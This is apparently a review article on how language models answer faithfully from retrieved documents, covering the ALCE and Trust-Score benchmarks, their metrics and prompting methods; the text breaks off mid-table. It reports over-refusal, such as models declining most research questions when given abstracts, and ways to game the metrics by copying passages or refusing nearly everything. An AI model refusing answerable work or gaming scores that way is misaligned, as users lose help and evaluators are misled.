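# Training language models to answer faithfully from retrieved documents: preference training compared with prompting

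## What is a faithful answer from retrieved documents?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds documents relevant to a question, and a language model writes the answer with those documents in its input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, where they joined a text generator to a searchable collection that its operators could replace as the world changed. RAG's main attraction is still that it can supply information the model lacks, such as a client's private files or news from after its training ended. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in their review of the field, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, call RAG the default way to give a model knowledge it did not get from training.

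The basic procedure is to search for relevant passages, put them in the model's prompt, and have the model answer from them. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) used a version that later studies copied, in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each, and a retriever (the search program) ranked the passages by how well they matched each question. They put the best few, usually five, in the prompt as a numbered list, along with the question and an instruction to cite. The model then wrote its answer, with the numbers of the supporting passages after each statement.

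In this arrangement, the model does not control the search. In many newer, "agentic" systems, the model chooses whether to search, what to search for and how often. Either way, the model must then write its answer from the retrieved text in its prompt.

The model doesn't have to use the retrieved text in that last step. It computes each word from the whole prompt and from its own weights, which store what it learned in training, called its parametric knowledge. If a user asks for the capital of France and the prompt includes five passages about Paris, the model will write "Paris" and cite one of them. It would have written "Paris" without the passages too, so a reader can't tell from the answer whether the model used them or its parametric knowledge.

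Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, compare the task to a reading-comprehension test, where the answer must come from the passage rather than from what the candidate already knew. Ordinary training may not prepare a model well for such a test. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that, in three datasets used to teach models to follow instructions, few examples depend on any text the user supplies. It hypothesizes that models therefore learn to give such text too little weight.

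It is harder to establish how often models answer from memory when it conflicts with the supplied text. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, sums up the research as showing that models often ignore the text in such cases. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found a less consistent pattern when they gave 31 models statements that contradicted what the models had learned, such as a wrong capital for a country. Larger models tended to stick to memorised answers, and so did models in general when the name was a common one, though the effect of common names disappeared in two of the bigger models. Rewording the question alone could shift a model's reliance on memory by up to 80 percentage points. By contrast, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment in which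 models followed a fluent passage against their own memory 96% of the time. The main problem is therefore that an operator can't count on models to follow either the documents or their memory, rather than that models generally ignore documents.

### Faithful is not the same as true

A faithful (or grounded) answer is one whose every claim follows from the supplied documents, whether or not those documents are true. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test whether a statement *s* follows from a source text *P* by asking whether an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". The reader may do a little reasoning. For example, if a passage says that George Harrison was born in February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968, then according to the passage he was 25 when it came out, even though the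 passage doesn't state his age. The test deliberately doesn't measure whether *P* is correct, and Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other methods.

An invented example shows how the two can differ. Somebody asks, "When did the Harrow Point lighthouse open, and how tall is it?" The search returns two short documents.

- Document 1, from a town history: "The lighthouse at Harrow Point opened in 1887."
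- Document 2, from a visitor leaflet: "The Harrow Point lighthouse is 31 metres tall."

The leaflet has a misprint. The tower is really 34 metres tall. Here are four things a model might write:

| Response | Does it follow from the documents? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1887 (Document 1)." | Yes | Yes |
| "It is 31 metres tall (Document 2)." | Yes | No |
| "It is 34 metres tall (Document 2)." | No | Yes |
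| "I could not find an answer in the documents." | Makes no claim about the lighthouse | Makes no claim about the lighthouse |

The answer "31 metres" is preferable to "34 metres" because the reader can check it against the source. A reader who follows the citation finds "31 metres" in the leaflet and can then decide how far to trust the leaflet. If the answer were "34 metres", the reader would find a different number there and couldn't tell whether the model had remembered correctly or invented the figure. The drawback of this preference is that a mistake in a document goes straight into the answer. Instructions to refuse offer little protection because, as Setiawan (2026) says in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, they tell the model to check whether the context is sufficient, not whether it is correct.

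The refusal asserts nothing about the lighthouse, so it can't be unfaithful about it. Whether it is the right response depends on what the search found. Song and colleagues call a question answerable if the documents support at least one gold claim, meaning a fact in the benchmark's reference answer. The lighthouse question is answerable because Document 1 has the date, so the refusal is a mistake. It would still be a mistake if the search had missed the leaflet. If the search had found neither document, refusing would be the only correct response, even for a model that had learned the date in training.

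### Five ways to get it wrong

Song and colleagues sort the errors into five types and call all of them "hallucinations", though most people use that word only for made-up content.

- An inaccurate answer fails to cover the claims in the reference answer. Suppose the leaflet had the correct height. A model that gave the date and left out the height would have made this error, though everything it wrote was faithful.
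- Answering when it should refuse, or over-responsiveness. One question in Song and colleagues' paper is how many state parks Virginia has, and the reference answer is 38. The retrieved passage mentions 30 National Park Service units and 38 *miles* of the Appalachian Trail, but no count of state parks. A model that answered "38" would be right and would still have committed the error.
- Refusing when it could answer. This is the refusal in the lighthouse table.
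- A redundant citation adds a document that the statement does not need, as when a model cites both documents for "It opened in 1887".
- An improper citation does not support its statement. Citing only the leaflet for the opening date would be an example, since the leaflet has nothing about dates.

To measure how often each error occurs, Song and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7b, an open model with seven billion parameters, and ran it on about 70,000 combinations of a question with a set of documents. About 41,000 responses (59%) had at least one error. Inaccurate answers were the most common (14,783), followed by answers that should have been refusals (13,067), redundant citations (12,656), improper citations (9,592) and unwarranted refusals (8,786). Some responses had more than one type of error. Ordinary users would not see errors at this rate, because Song and colleagues mixed relevant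 and irrelevant documents to provoke them. Still, the model answered in thousands of cases where it should have refused, and refused in thousands where it should have answered. Making it more cautious would reduce the first error but increase the second. It needs training or usable instructions to distinguish the questions its documents answer from those they don't.

Faithfulness alone is not enough. A model that refused every question would never make an unfaithful claim, but it would be useless.

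It can be hard to tell a refusal from an answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) presents a benchmark built from the video game Minecraft. Some of its questions are about items added to the game's documentation after the researchers had frozen their document collection. One question is about how much protection copper horse armor provides, but the retrieved pages covered only the leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor is not a recognised item and would therefore provide 0 points (the real figure is 4). Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial. It is a claim about the game that nothing in the documents supports, though it sounds careful and a hurried reader might take it for a refusal. In Song and colleagues' scheme, it belongs with cases where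 the model answers when it should refuse.

### Prompting and training

There are two broad ways to get a model to do better, and they differ in what they change.

Prompting changes the model's input but not its weights. The simplest kind is an instruction. Song and colleagues' default prompt tells the model to use only the supplied search results and to cite them for every factual claim. Their refusal prompt adds that if none of the documents contains the answer, the model must reply only with a fixed sentence of apology. The other kind is demonstration, or in-context learning (ICL). Gao and colleagues put two worked examples before the real question to give the model a pattern to continue. Anyone who can send text to a model can use and quickly revise these prompts, including customers of a company that keeps its weights secret. However, the model must process the added text with every question.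 Song and colleagues' two demonstrations include five passages each, which adds about 1,000 words to every query. Demonstrations also took up scarce room in 2023, when Gao and colleagues' main model could safely fit only five passages in its prompt. Current models accept far longer inputs, so the remaining drawbacks are mostly expense and slower responses.

Training changes the model's weights so that it should behave as wanted without a worked example each time. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate good answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question and documents, one better and one worse, and makes the better one more probable relative to the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method Song and colleagues chose, does this without a separate model to score the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers,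 a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

All of these take more work at the start. For Trust-Align, their set of preference pairs, Song and colleagues assembled about 19,000 pairs, had GPT-4 write good answers from the gold claims, and then updated every parameter of each open model they trained, the largest of which had eight billion. Somebody also needs access to the weights. Tang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is often not an option because a black-box model does not expose them. That seems a little too strong, since Song and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenAI's closed GPT-4o, though only by imitation. In general, a customer can use only the kinds of training that the model's owner offers.

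Training can also damage abilities the model already had. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports that fine-tuning Vicuna-7B, a small chat model, on tasks that depend on a supplied text made it more faithful but lowered its score for following instructions by 37.9%. The model is old and the training did not use preference pairs, so there's no reason to expect a drop of that size elsewhere. Still, damage from fine-tuning can affect every use of the model, while an instruction in a prompt affects only the requests that include it.

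Careless training may even make the original problem worse. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes earlier work by Goyal and colleagues in which fine-tuning strengthened a model's reliance on memory when many of the training answers were already stored there, presumably because the model could get those examples right without using the documents. Whether training helps therefore depends a good deal on which questions and documents it includes.

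### Where complete reliance on documents is the wrong goal

Song and colleagues explain in a footnote that they study only complete groundedness, where every claim must come from the documents. They acknowledge that many applications also expect the model to use its own knowledge, with the documents there to improve the answer. A lawyer who asks what a contract provides wants an answer based only on the document. Someone who wants a chemistry concept explained probably wants the model to use its own knowledge too, and would be annoyed if it refused to answer just because the search returned the wrong pages.

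*MuninAI* (2026), a study of AI systems for research groups, compared models that received only a question with the same models given five retrieved abstracts. Qwen3.6 declined to answer 75% of the time with the abstracts and 23% without them; for Qwen3.8 the figures were 50% and 4%. When the search had missed the relevant paper, the models treated the abstracts as authoritative and declined to answer, although without any abstracts they answered some of those questions correctly from memory. The study counts these refusals as failures, reasonably, given its purposes. Under Song and colleagues' rule, however, a model should refuse when the documents lack the answer.

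Other researchers define a faithful answer differently. In *DeclineCraft*, a model may use both the retrieved documents and its own knowledge, and should abstain only when the two together cannot support an answer. *Task Matters* (2025) finds that the same passage can help or harm depending on whether the task calls for the supplied text or the model's own knowledge. *When Context Misleads* (2026) proposes identifying the user's intent before choosing which source should prevail.

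## How do ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5 measure faithfulness?

Scoring faithfulness automatically requires questions with known answers, a few documents for each question, and a program that can tell whether a document supports a sentence. Song and colleagues took their questions from ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5, three existing datasets that were built to test question answering in general and didn't require models to cite anything. Gao and colleagues added that requirement in 2023, when they combined the three into a benchmark called ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation). It became the usual test for cited answers. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, counted nine studies that had reused ALCE. It found only one other benchmark with more than one use, which had two.

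### The three datasets

ASQA contains factual questions with more than one right answer. *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" A revolution replaced one ruler with another that year, so a good answer names both and explains the change. Each question comes with two to six more specific versions and a short answer to each. Annotators wrote a paragraph, of about 65 words on average, that covers all of them. ALCE uses the short answers as its gold claims, and a program checks whether each one appears word for word in the model's text.

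Word matching is a crude test that can be too lenient or too harsh. Stelmakh and colleagues asked T5, an older text generator, who won the mayor's race in St. Petersburg, Florida. Rick Kriseman won in 2013 and 2017, and Bill Foster won in 2009. T5 wrote that Kriseman won in 2016, when there was no election, then that Rick Baker won in 2017, and then that Kriseman beat Baker in 2017. Word matching would still credit T5 with two of the three answers, because the name "Kriseman" appears in its text. The test can be too harsh when a question has several readings. People who answered without seeing the list of specific versions of the question wrote paragraphs containing only 51.8% of the expected short answers. A middling score on ASQA may therefore mean that the writer read the question differently from the annotators.

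In *QAMPARI*, Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues (2022) collected questions whose answers are lists, such as "What players were drafted by the Brooklyn Nets?" They generated most of the questions from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia, and the rest from Wikipedia's own tables. Paid workers then checked the answers against Wikipedia and rewrote the questions in natural English. Every question has at least five answers, and the average is 13. The answers are usually scattered over many pages, so five short passages rarely contain them all. ALCE therefore gives full recall to any response with five correct answers.

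QAMPARI (Amouyal et al.) takes its evidence from an August 2021 copy of Wikipedia, but ALCE searches a December 2018 copy, so some of the gold answers may not be in ALCE's collection.

ELI5 takes its name from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) collected 272,000 of the forum's questions, such as "How do Jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems?", and used the answer with the most votes as the reference. These answers average 130 words. Wikipedia covers too few of the topics, so ALCE searches a collection of 899 million passages from the web.

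Explanations can't be marked by looking for a name or a date, and they aren't easy for people to mark either. Annotators interviewed for *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) often didn't know the subject and needed about two minutes to compare a pair of answers. Gao and colleagues therefore had a language model reduce each reference answer to three short claims. They then used TRUE, an entailment model (a classifier that judges whether one text supports another), to decide which claims a response supports. They checked 120 of these claims by hand and found that 112 were relevant and matched the reference answer.

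Three claims can still summarize an answer poorly. In one example from Song and colleagues, the question is how fitness trackers know that someone is asleep. The first claim is that heart rate and inactivity together determine the assessment, and the other two repeat this for inactivity and heart rate separately, so a response with only that idea could earn full marks. In another example, the question is why burns blister, and the claims left out that blisters protect the skin underneath, which was much of the explanation.

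### How ALCE scores citations

ALCE scores fluency, correctness and citations separately. The citation scores, recall and precision, matter most here because only they test whether the documents support the answer. Both depend on the outputs of the TRUE model, and human raters agreed with those outputs in 85% of cases for recall and 78% for precision.

Let *s* be a statement in the response: one sentence, or one entry in a QAMPARI list. Let *C* be all the passages cited for it, joined together, and let *c* be one of them. Write φ(*P*, *s*) = 1 if TRUE finds that the text *P* supports *s*, and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

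- Citation recall of *s* is 1 if *s* has at least one citation and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- Citation precision of *c* is 1 if the recall of *s* is 1 and, in addition, either φ(*c*, *s*) = 1 or φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 0. Otherwise it is 0.

A statement passes if its citations together support it. A citation passes if its statement passes and either the citation supports the statement by itself or the other citations don't support the statement without it. Suppose a statement cites documents 2, 4 and 5, which together support it. If document 2 doesn't support the statement by itself, but documents 4 and 5 together do, then the citation to document 2 is irrelevant and scores 0.

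The rule allows redundant citations, so if two passages each fully support a sentence, both score 1. Gao and colleagues wanted this because a reader may want a second source for medical advice. However, the rule is unfair to passages that give partial support. A document that confirms half of the sentence is reasonable to cite, but it scores 0 if the other cited documents confirm the whole sentence.

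A model can get nearly perfect citation scores without answering the question. Gao and colleagues tried copying out the top search result and citing that result as the source. On ASQA this earned 99.4 for both recall and precision, far above ChatGPT's 73.6 and 72.5. Copying only the first two sentences earned 98.7. ALCE includes other scores to detect such copying. The full passage was much too long to pass for a human answer, so it scored 20.8 for fluency against ChatGPT's 66.6. Its correctness score was 35.1, not far below ChatGPT's 40.4, so only fluency clearly exposed it. The two sentences were fluent but contained few of the gold claims, and scored 18.9 for correctness. Song and colleagues' later measure, Trust-Score, has no fluency component, so it has less protection against a model that copies.

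### Why correctness should count only what the documents contain

ALCE's correctness score doesn't depend on where a claim came from. If the gold claim is in the response, the model gets credit, even if none of the five passages mentions it. Gao and colleagues' own results show how much this matters. They tested ChatGPT with five passages, and again with no passages at all:

| | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
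|---|---|---|---|
| Gold claims covered by the five passages (%) | 56.8 | 31.6 | 9.6 |
| ChatGPT's correctness with the passages | 40.4 | 20.8 | 12.0 |
| ChatGPT's correctness without them | 38.3 | 32.9 | 18.6 |

(The QAMPARI figures are for recall, with the allowance for five correct entries.)

On ELI5, the passages supported 9.6% of the gold claims, so a model that relied only on them could have scored at most about 9.6. ChatGPT scored 12.0, so it must have got some of its claims from elsewhere. It scored even higher without documents. Ranking systems by this score would therefore favor answering ELI5 and QAMPARI questions without documents.

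Song and colleagues object that the score rewards memory, since a model that ignores its documents can in principle reach 100% while a faithful one can't. They also object that scores aren't comparable between questions, because the highest score a faithful model can reach depends on which documents the search found. When Gao and colleagues gave ChatGPT the five most useful passages from the top 100 for each ELI5 question, its correctness rose from 12.0 to 21.3.

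Their remedy is to remove from the reckoning any gold claim that the documents don't support. For one question, let *G* be the gold claims, *D* the claims that the documents support, and *R* the claims in the response. Answer correctness (AC) is then

AC = |*G* ∩ *D* ∩ *R*| ÷ |*G* ∩ *D*|

or the number of gold claims found in both the documents and the response, divided by the number found in the documents. A model that reports everything relevant in its documents now scores 1 however poor the search was, and it gains nothing from a correct claim that it could only have remembered.

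AC therefore measures the model alone, not how useful the whole system is. If a QAMPARI question has 13 answers and the passages contain only one, a response with that one answer scores 1, though it might not be useful to a person who wanted the full list.

### The three parts of Trust-Score

Trust-Score averages three scores. Grounded refusals (F1_GR) tests whether the model answers and refuses the right questions. Answer correctness (F1_AC) summarises AC over the whole dataset. Grounded citations (F1_GC) does the same for ALCE's citation scores. Each is built from precision and recall, which combine as

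F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

so that a low value of either pulls the result down. The ingredients are:

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| F1_ref | Correct refusals ÷ all refusals | Correct refusals ÷ all unanswerable questions |
| F1_ans | Answerable questions answered ÷ all questions answered | Answerable questions answered ÷ all answerable questions |
| F1_AC | Total AC ÷ all questions answered | Total AC ÷ all answerable questions |
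| F1_GC | Average citation precision of the answers | Average citation recall of the answers |

Total AC adds up the scores of the answerable questions that the model answered. The rest is simple averaging:

F1_GR = (F1_ref + F1_ans) ÷ 2

Trust-Score = (F1_GR + F1_AC + F1_GC) ÷ 3

Song and colleagues report all of these as percentages.

The formula for citation precision printed in their paper omits ALCE's condition that the statement's recall must be 1, which could mislead somebody who tried to rebuild the metric. Taken literally, the formula would score a single citation that supports nothing at 100, since no other citation makes it redundant. The results suggest that their code includes the condition. PostCite, one method they tested, attaches a single citation to each statement, so its precision under the printed formula would always be 100. For one small model on ASQA, they report a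 precision of 8.23, identical to its recall, as ALCE's rule would produce.

### A worked example

One ASQA question asks when "under God" entered the American Pledge of Allegiance. Stelmakh and colleagues list five readings of it, which have three different dates as their answers. An attorney called Louis Bowman introduced the words at a society meeting on February 12, 1948. The board of the Knights of Columbus, a Catholic organisation, resolved to add them on April 30, 1951. The change became law on June 14, 1954. To keep the arithmetic short, count each date as one gold claim, and suppose that the search returns three documents, loosely adapted from the passages in the paper:

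- Document 1: Bowman led the society in a pledge that included "under God" on February 12, 1948.
- Document 2: The Knights of Columbus began to use the words in 1951.
- Document 3: President Eisenhower signed the bill that added the words on June 14, 1954.

An imaginary model outputs this answer: "The words became law on June 14, 1954 (Documents 2 and 3). The Knights of Columbus had resolved to add them on April 30, 1951 (Document 2)."

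Under ALCE's rule, the response includes two of the three gold claims, so its correctness is 67%. Song and colleagues' rule excludes April 30, 1951, because Document 2 gives only the year, so the exact date in the response's second sentence doesn't count toward AC, even though it is true. The response includes one of the two remaining gold claims (it leaves out Bowman), so AC is 1/2.

Documents 2 and 3 together support the first sentence, so its citation recall is 1. Document 2 doesn't support the full date in the second sentence, so that sentence's recall is 0. The average recall is 1/2. In the first sentence, Document 3 has a citation precision of 1 because it supports the sentence alone, while Document 2 has a precision of 0 because it adds no support. Document 2 also has a precision of 0 in the second sentence, because that sentence has a recall of 0. The average precision over the three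 citations is 1/3.

F1_GR is calculated over more than one question, so a second example is needed. DeCLaRe Lab's *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*, a set of slides on Song and colleagues' work, includes the question of where Barack Obama was born. The documents give his date of birth, his mother's age and his move to Indonesia at six, but no birthplace, so the model should refuse. Instead, it answers that he was born in Hawaii on August 4, 1961, and cites the document with the date. This response has no supported statement, so its citation recall and precision are both 0.

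Here is how the imaginary model would score on this two-question test, and how it would have scored if it had refused the question about Obama:

| | Answers both | Refuses the second |
|---|---|---|
| F1_GR | 33.3 | 100 |
| F1_AC | 33.3 | 50 |
| F1_GC | 20 | 40 |
| Trust-Score | 28.9 | 63.3 |

The reply about the Pledge is the same in both columns. Answering the unanswerable question lowers all three parts of the score. It lowers F1_GR directly, reduces the precision half of F1_AC, which divides by the number of questions answered, and adds a bad citation to the average for F1_GC.

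DeCLaRe Lab uses the Obama example to argue that earlier benchmarks would have rated such an answer as good, which seems only half right. ALCE's correctness score would count "Hawaii" as correct, but its citation recall would be 0, provided that TRUE detected that the cited document doesn't mention Hawaii. However, ALCE gave no credit for declining to answer.

### Which questions are answerable?

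F1_GR and F1_AC both depend on knowing which questions the documents can answer. Nobody read all the documents to find out. Song and colleagues used a program that works in two steps for ASQA and QAMPARI:

1. It looks for the wording of each gold claim in the documents. If the wording isn't there, the program treats the claim as unsupported and goes no further, which saves computing time.
2. If the wording is there, TRUE judges whether the document supports the gold answer as an answer to that question. Its verdict is final.

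A question is answerable if at least one gold claim passes both word matching and the TRUE check. Earlier studies used only word matching. For the question about Virginia's state parks, word matching finds the "38" in "38 miles" and labels the question answerable. TRUE rejects that match, so the right response is a refusal.

Accidental word matches are common. TRUE's check reduces the number of questions that count as answerable from 779 to 610 of 948 in ASQA, and from 586 to 295 of 1,000 in QAMPARI, compared with word matching alone. In ELI5, 207 of 1,000 questions are answerable. Its gold claims are whole sentences that would hardly ever appear word for word in a web page, so whether a question counts as answerable there presumably depends almost entirely on TRUE.

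The choice of labels has a large effect on the scores. Song and colleagues used both sets of labels to score the same responses from one of their trained models, based on LLaMA-3-8b. On QAMPARI, its F1_GR was 70.73 with TRUE's check and 56.84 without it.

The two-step procedure can also discard correct answers. For example, the first step discards the gold answer "38" if a document has "thirty-eight" instead and the dataset doesn't list the two as equivalent.

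This is a bigger worry for ELI5, where a question can have many good answers but the labels depend on three claims from a single Reddit reply. When Fan and colleagues read 500 examples, they judged that the supporting text fully answered 65% of the questions. Under Song and colleagues' labels, only 21% of questions are answerable, even though the documents need to support just one of the three claims. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Fan and colleagues' supporting text was longer (858 words on average, against about 500 in five passages) and came from a different search. But some of the gap probably comes from documents that answer the question well without supporting any of the Reddit reply's claims. A model that used such a document properly would be penalised for not refusing. Results on ELI5 therefore deserve less confidence than results on ASQA, and a very low answered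 ratio (AR, the share of questions that a model answers) on ELI5 isn't necessarily a good result.

### What do trivial models score?

The share of answerable questions differs so much between the datasets that the same behaviour can look good on one and bad on another. Consider a model that answers everything. On ASQA, 64.3% of its answers are to answerable questions, and it misses none of them, so F1_ans is 78.3. It never refuses, so F1_ref is 0, and the average is 39.15. In general, if a share *a* of the questions is answerable, always answering earns an F1_GR of *a* ÷ (1 + *a*), and always refusing earns (1 − *a*) ÷ (2 − *a*). For the three datasets that gives:

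| | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions | 610 of 948 | 295 of 1,000 | 207 of 1,000 |
| F1_GR for always answering | 39.15 | 22.78 | 17.15 |
| F1_GR for always refusing | 26.28 | 41.35 | 44.23 |
| Trust-Score for always refusing | 8.76 | 13.78 | 14.74 |

Given worked examples and the refusal prompt, LLaMA-2-7b refused every question in ASQA and QAMPARI, and LLaMA-3-8b refused every question in ELI5. Both models received the scores in the table.

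On ELI5, a model that refuses every question can get a higher Trust-Score than one that tries to answer. Qwen-2.5-1.5b, a small open model, answered 99.4% of the questions under the same kind of prompt and scored 14.44, slightly less than it would have scored by refusing them all.

Both extremes score below a model that refuses at random at the right rate. Suppose a model ignored its documents and answered a random 64.3% of the ASQA questions, which is the proportion that should be answered. Precision and recall would both be about 64.3 for its answers and about 35.7 for its refusals, giving an F1_GR of about 50. The same reasoning gives 50 for QAMPARI and ELI5, and no other rate of random refusal does better. The useful baseline for F1_GR is therefore 50, not 0. LLaMA-3.2-1b, prompted with worked examples, answered 60% of the ASQA questions, which is close to the right proportion, but its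 F1_GR of 50.94 shows that it was barely better than chance at choosing which ones to answer.

F1_AC has its own weakness on ASQA. A model that answered every question and reported every gold claim in its documents would have a recall of 100 and a precision of 64.3, for an F1_AC of 78.3, even though it should have refused 338 of the questions. A more careful model that refused those 338, but also mistakenly refused many answerable questions, could easily have a lower F1_AC.

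F1_GC is the easiest of the three scores to misread, because it covers only the questions that a model answers. With worked examples and the refusal prompt, LLaMA-3-8b had an F1_GC of 86.50 on ASQA, and GPT-4 had 84.35 with the same kind of prompt. But GPT-4 answered 87% of the questions, while LLaMA-3-8b answered 1.48%, or about 14 of 948. LLaMA-3-8b's other scores were poor (3.01 for F1_AC and 28.58 for F1_GR), but the citations in those 14 answers raised its Trust-Score to 39.36, from the 8.76 it would have scored by refusing every question.

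By the formulas above, even a model that answered one question perfectly, with perfect citations, and refused the other 947 would have an F1_GC of 100 and a Trust-Score of about 42. Qwen-2.5-1.5b, which answered nearly every ASQA question with an F1_AC of 50.55 but very poor citations, had a Trust-Score of 32.99. A high F1_GC means little without the answered ratio, which Song and colleagues report beside every Trust-Score.

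## How far can prompting alone go?

The standard recipe for prompting a model to give cited answers comes from Gao and colleagues, and Song and colleagues reused it. For each question, a program assembles a prompt with four parts:

1. An instruction asks for an accurate, concise answer that uses only the search results, "some of which might be irrelevant". It requires a citation for every factual claim, allows up to three documents per statement, and asks the model to cite no more of them than the statement needs.
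2. A worked example gives five numbered passages, a question, and a good answer with citations after each statement.
3. A second worked example has the same layout.
4. The new question comes last, with its own five passages and the word "Answer:", after which the model starts writing.

The citation rules match ALCE's scores, since citing every claim helps recall and leaving out unnecessary documents helps precision. Gao and colleagues varied the prompt and found that detailed instructions improved the citations of models already trained to follow instructions, and that including at least one example improved performance.

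Prompting relies heavily on earlier instruction training. LLaMA-13B, which had only learned to continue text, had a citation recall of 10.6 on ASQA. Vicuna-13B, the same model further trained on instructions, scored 51.1. The original LLaMA models could copy facts from the passages, but they cited the wrong passages or none. "Prompting alone" therefore means only that the model gets no further training for this particular task.

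### Variations from 2023

Gao and colleagues also tried several changes to the method, mostly with the version of ChatGPT available in March 2023. Their main difficulty was that only five full passages fit in the prompt, so they had ChatGPT shorten each one, either by summarizing it or by copying out the useful parts (snippets). On ASQA this cut the passages to about a sixth of their length, so ten could fit.

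Another version let the model search while it was writing, one query at a time. In a fourth, the model answered from memory without any passages, and a retrieval program then cited the passage that best matched each sentence. The last version had the model write four answers using the ordinary method and kept the one with the highest citation recall, as measured by TRUE.

| ChatGPT with | ASQA correctness | ASQA citation recall | QAMPARI correctness | QAMPARI citation recall | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 citation recall |
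|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five full passages | 40.4 | 73.6 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 12.0 | 51.1 |
| Ten summaries | 43.3 | 68.9 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 12.5 | 51.5 |
| Ten snippets | 41.4 | 65.3 | 24.5 | 22.9 | 14.3 | 50.4 |
| Search while writing | 32.4 | 58.3 | 17.2 | 14.9 | 13.4 | 45.6 |
| No passages, citations added later | 38.3 | 26.7 | 32.9 | 10.0 | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| Best of four answers | 40.2 | 84.8 | 22.8 | 21.2 | 11.4 | 69.3 |

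Summaries and snippets gave the model more of the answers, and correctness rose on all three datasets. Citations got worse on ASQA, which Gao and colleagues attribute to detail lost in shortening the passages. Letting the model open the full text of a passage on demand recovered most of the lost citation recall on ASQA (73.4), but correctness fell to 39.1.

Searching while writing did badly because ChatGPT had to write its queries before seeing any passages and struggled to make them specific. This is probably the most dated of the results, now that agentic search is common.

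A more basic problem with adding citations afterwards is that nothing in the procedure makes the model base its claims on the documents, so the retrieval program often has to find a citation for a sentence that no passage supports. Gao and colleagues found that many of the answers were correct but unlike any of the retrieved text. Song and colleagues got a similar result with LLaMA-3-8b on ASQA. Under the default prompt, its F1_GC was 61.59 with the ordinary recipe and 17.89 with citations added later.

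They also tried using TRUE to select the citations, and F1_GC fell to 3.18. This is hard to explain, because TRUE is also used for scoring, so the citations it selects should score well. The figure may reflect a problem in how they ran the method.

Choosing the best of four answers improved citations the most on ASQA and ELI5, but the automatic scores exaggerate the gain. The same model, TRUE, selected the best answer and then graded it, so an answer it wrongly approved was more likely to be chosen and also scored higher. Gao and colleagues therefore asked people to judge a sample. Recall on ASQA rose by 8.6 points as measured by TRUE and by 4.6 as measured by the human judges. On ELI5 the gains were 10.2 and 8.9. The method still improves citations, but it requires generating four answers to each question.

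Models have since come to accept longer prompts, which removes much of the need for summaries and snippets. Even in 2023, giving GPT-4 twenty passages instead of five raised its correctness on ASQA from 41.3 to 44.4 and its citation recall from 68.5 to 73.0. A version of ChatGPT with room for twenty passages didn't improve, so extra space helps only if the model can find the relevant information in it.

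### Making the passage harder to ignore

Telling a model to use only the search results may not stop it from giving a memorized answer. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) proposes rewriting the question so that memorized knowledge is less useful. An opinion-based prompt presents the passage as a narrator's statement and asks for the narrator's opinion.

For the lighthouse leaflet, such a prompt might be: "A guide said, 'The Harrow Point lighthouse is 31 metres tall.' How tall is it, in the guide's opinion?" A model may have learned in training that the tower is 34 metres tall, but it has learned nothing about this guide's opinion, so it has to use the statement to answer.

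The other main proposal is counterfactual demonstrations, which are worked examples where the passage contradicts a well-known fact and the sample answer follows the passage anyway. The two proposals worked best of the designs the paper tested. Plain instructions to read the context, which is essentially what the standard recipe uses, were less effective.

Both methods deal with conflicts between the passage and the model's memory, and both make the model more likely to repeat a misprint in the passage. The narrator device is awkward with five passages, because each would need its own narrator and the narrators might disagree. The device also doesn't produce citations.

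### Checking the answer and repairing it

A program can also check what the model writes and have it try again. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system. It counts as prompting because it doesn't train the model that writes the answers, though it adds a second model, TRUE, to check them.

Suppose the model first answers the lighthouse question with the sentence "The lighthouse opened in 1887 and is 34 metres tall", and cites both documents. TRUE classifies the sentence as unsupported by them, so the program deletes all of it, including the correct date.

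In the second stage, the model assesses each document separately for usefulness and, if it is useful, answers the question from that document alone. This produces "It opened in 1887" from the town history and "It is 31 metres tall" from the leaflet. TRUE checks each statement against its document, and the program, rather than the model, attaches the citation.

In the third stage, the model receives all the statements that survived, together with the original passages, and combines them into a readable answer.

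Qian and colleagues tested five open models. Each arrow in the table goes from the standard recipe's result to *VeriCite*'s. Correctness is as defined by ALCE.

| Model | ASQA correctness | ASQA citation F1 | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 38.4 → 41.6 | 69.5 → 77.7 | 12.8 → 10.6 | 38.3 → 59.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 35.7 → 38.9 | 77.7 → 74.9 | 11.3 → 9.9 | 43.0 → 50.7 |
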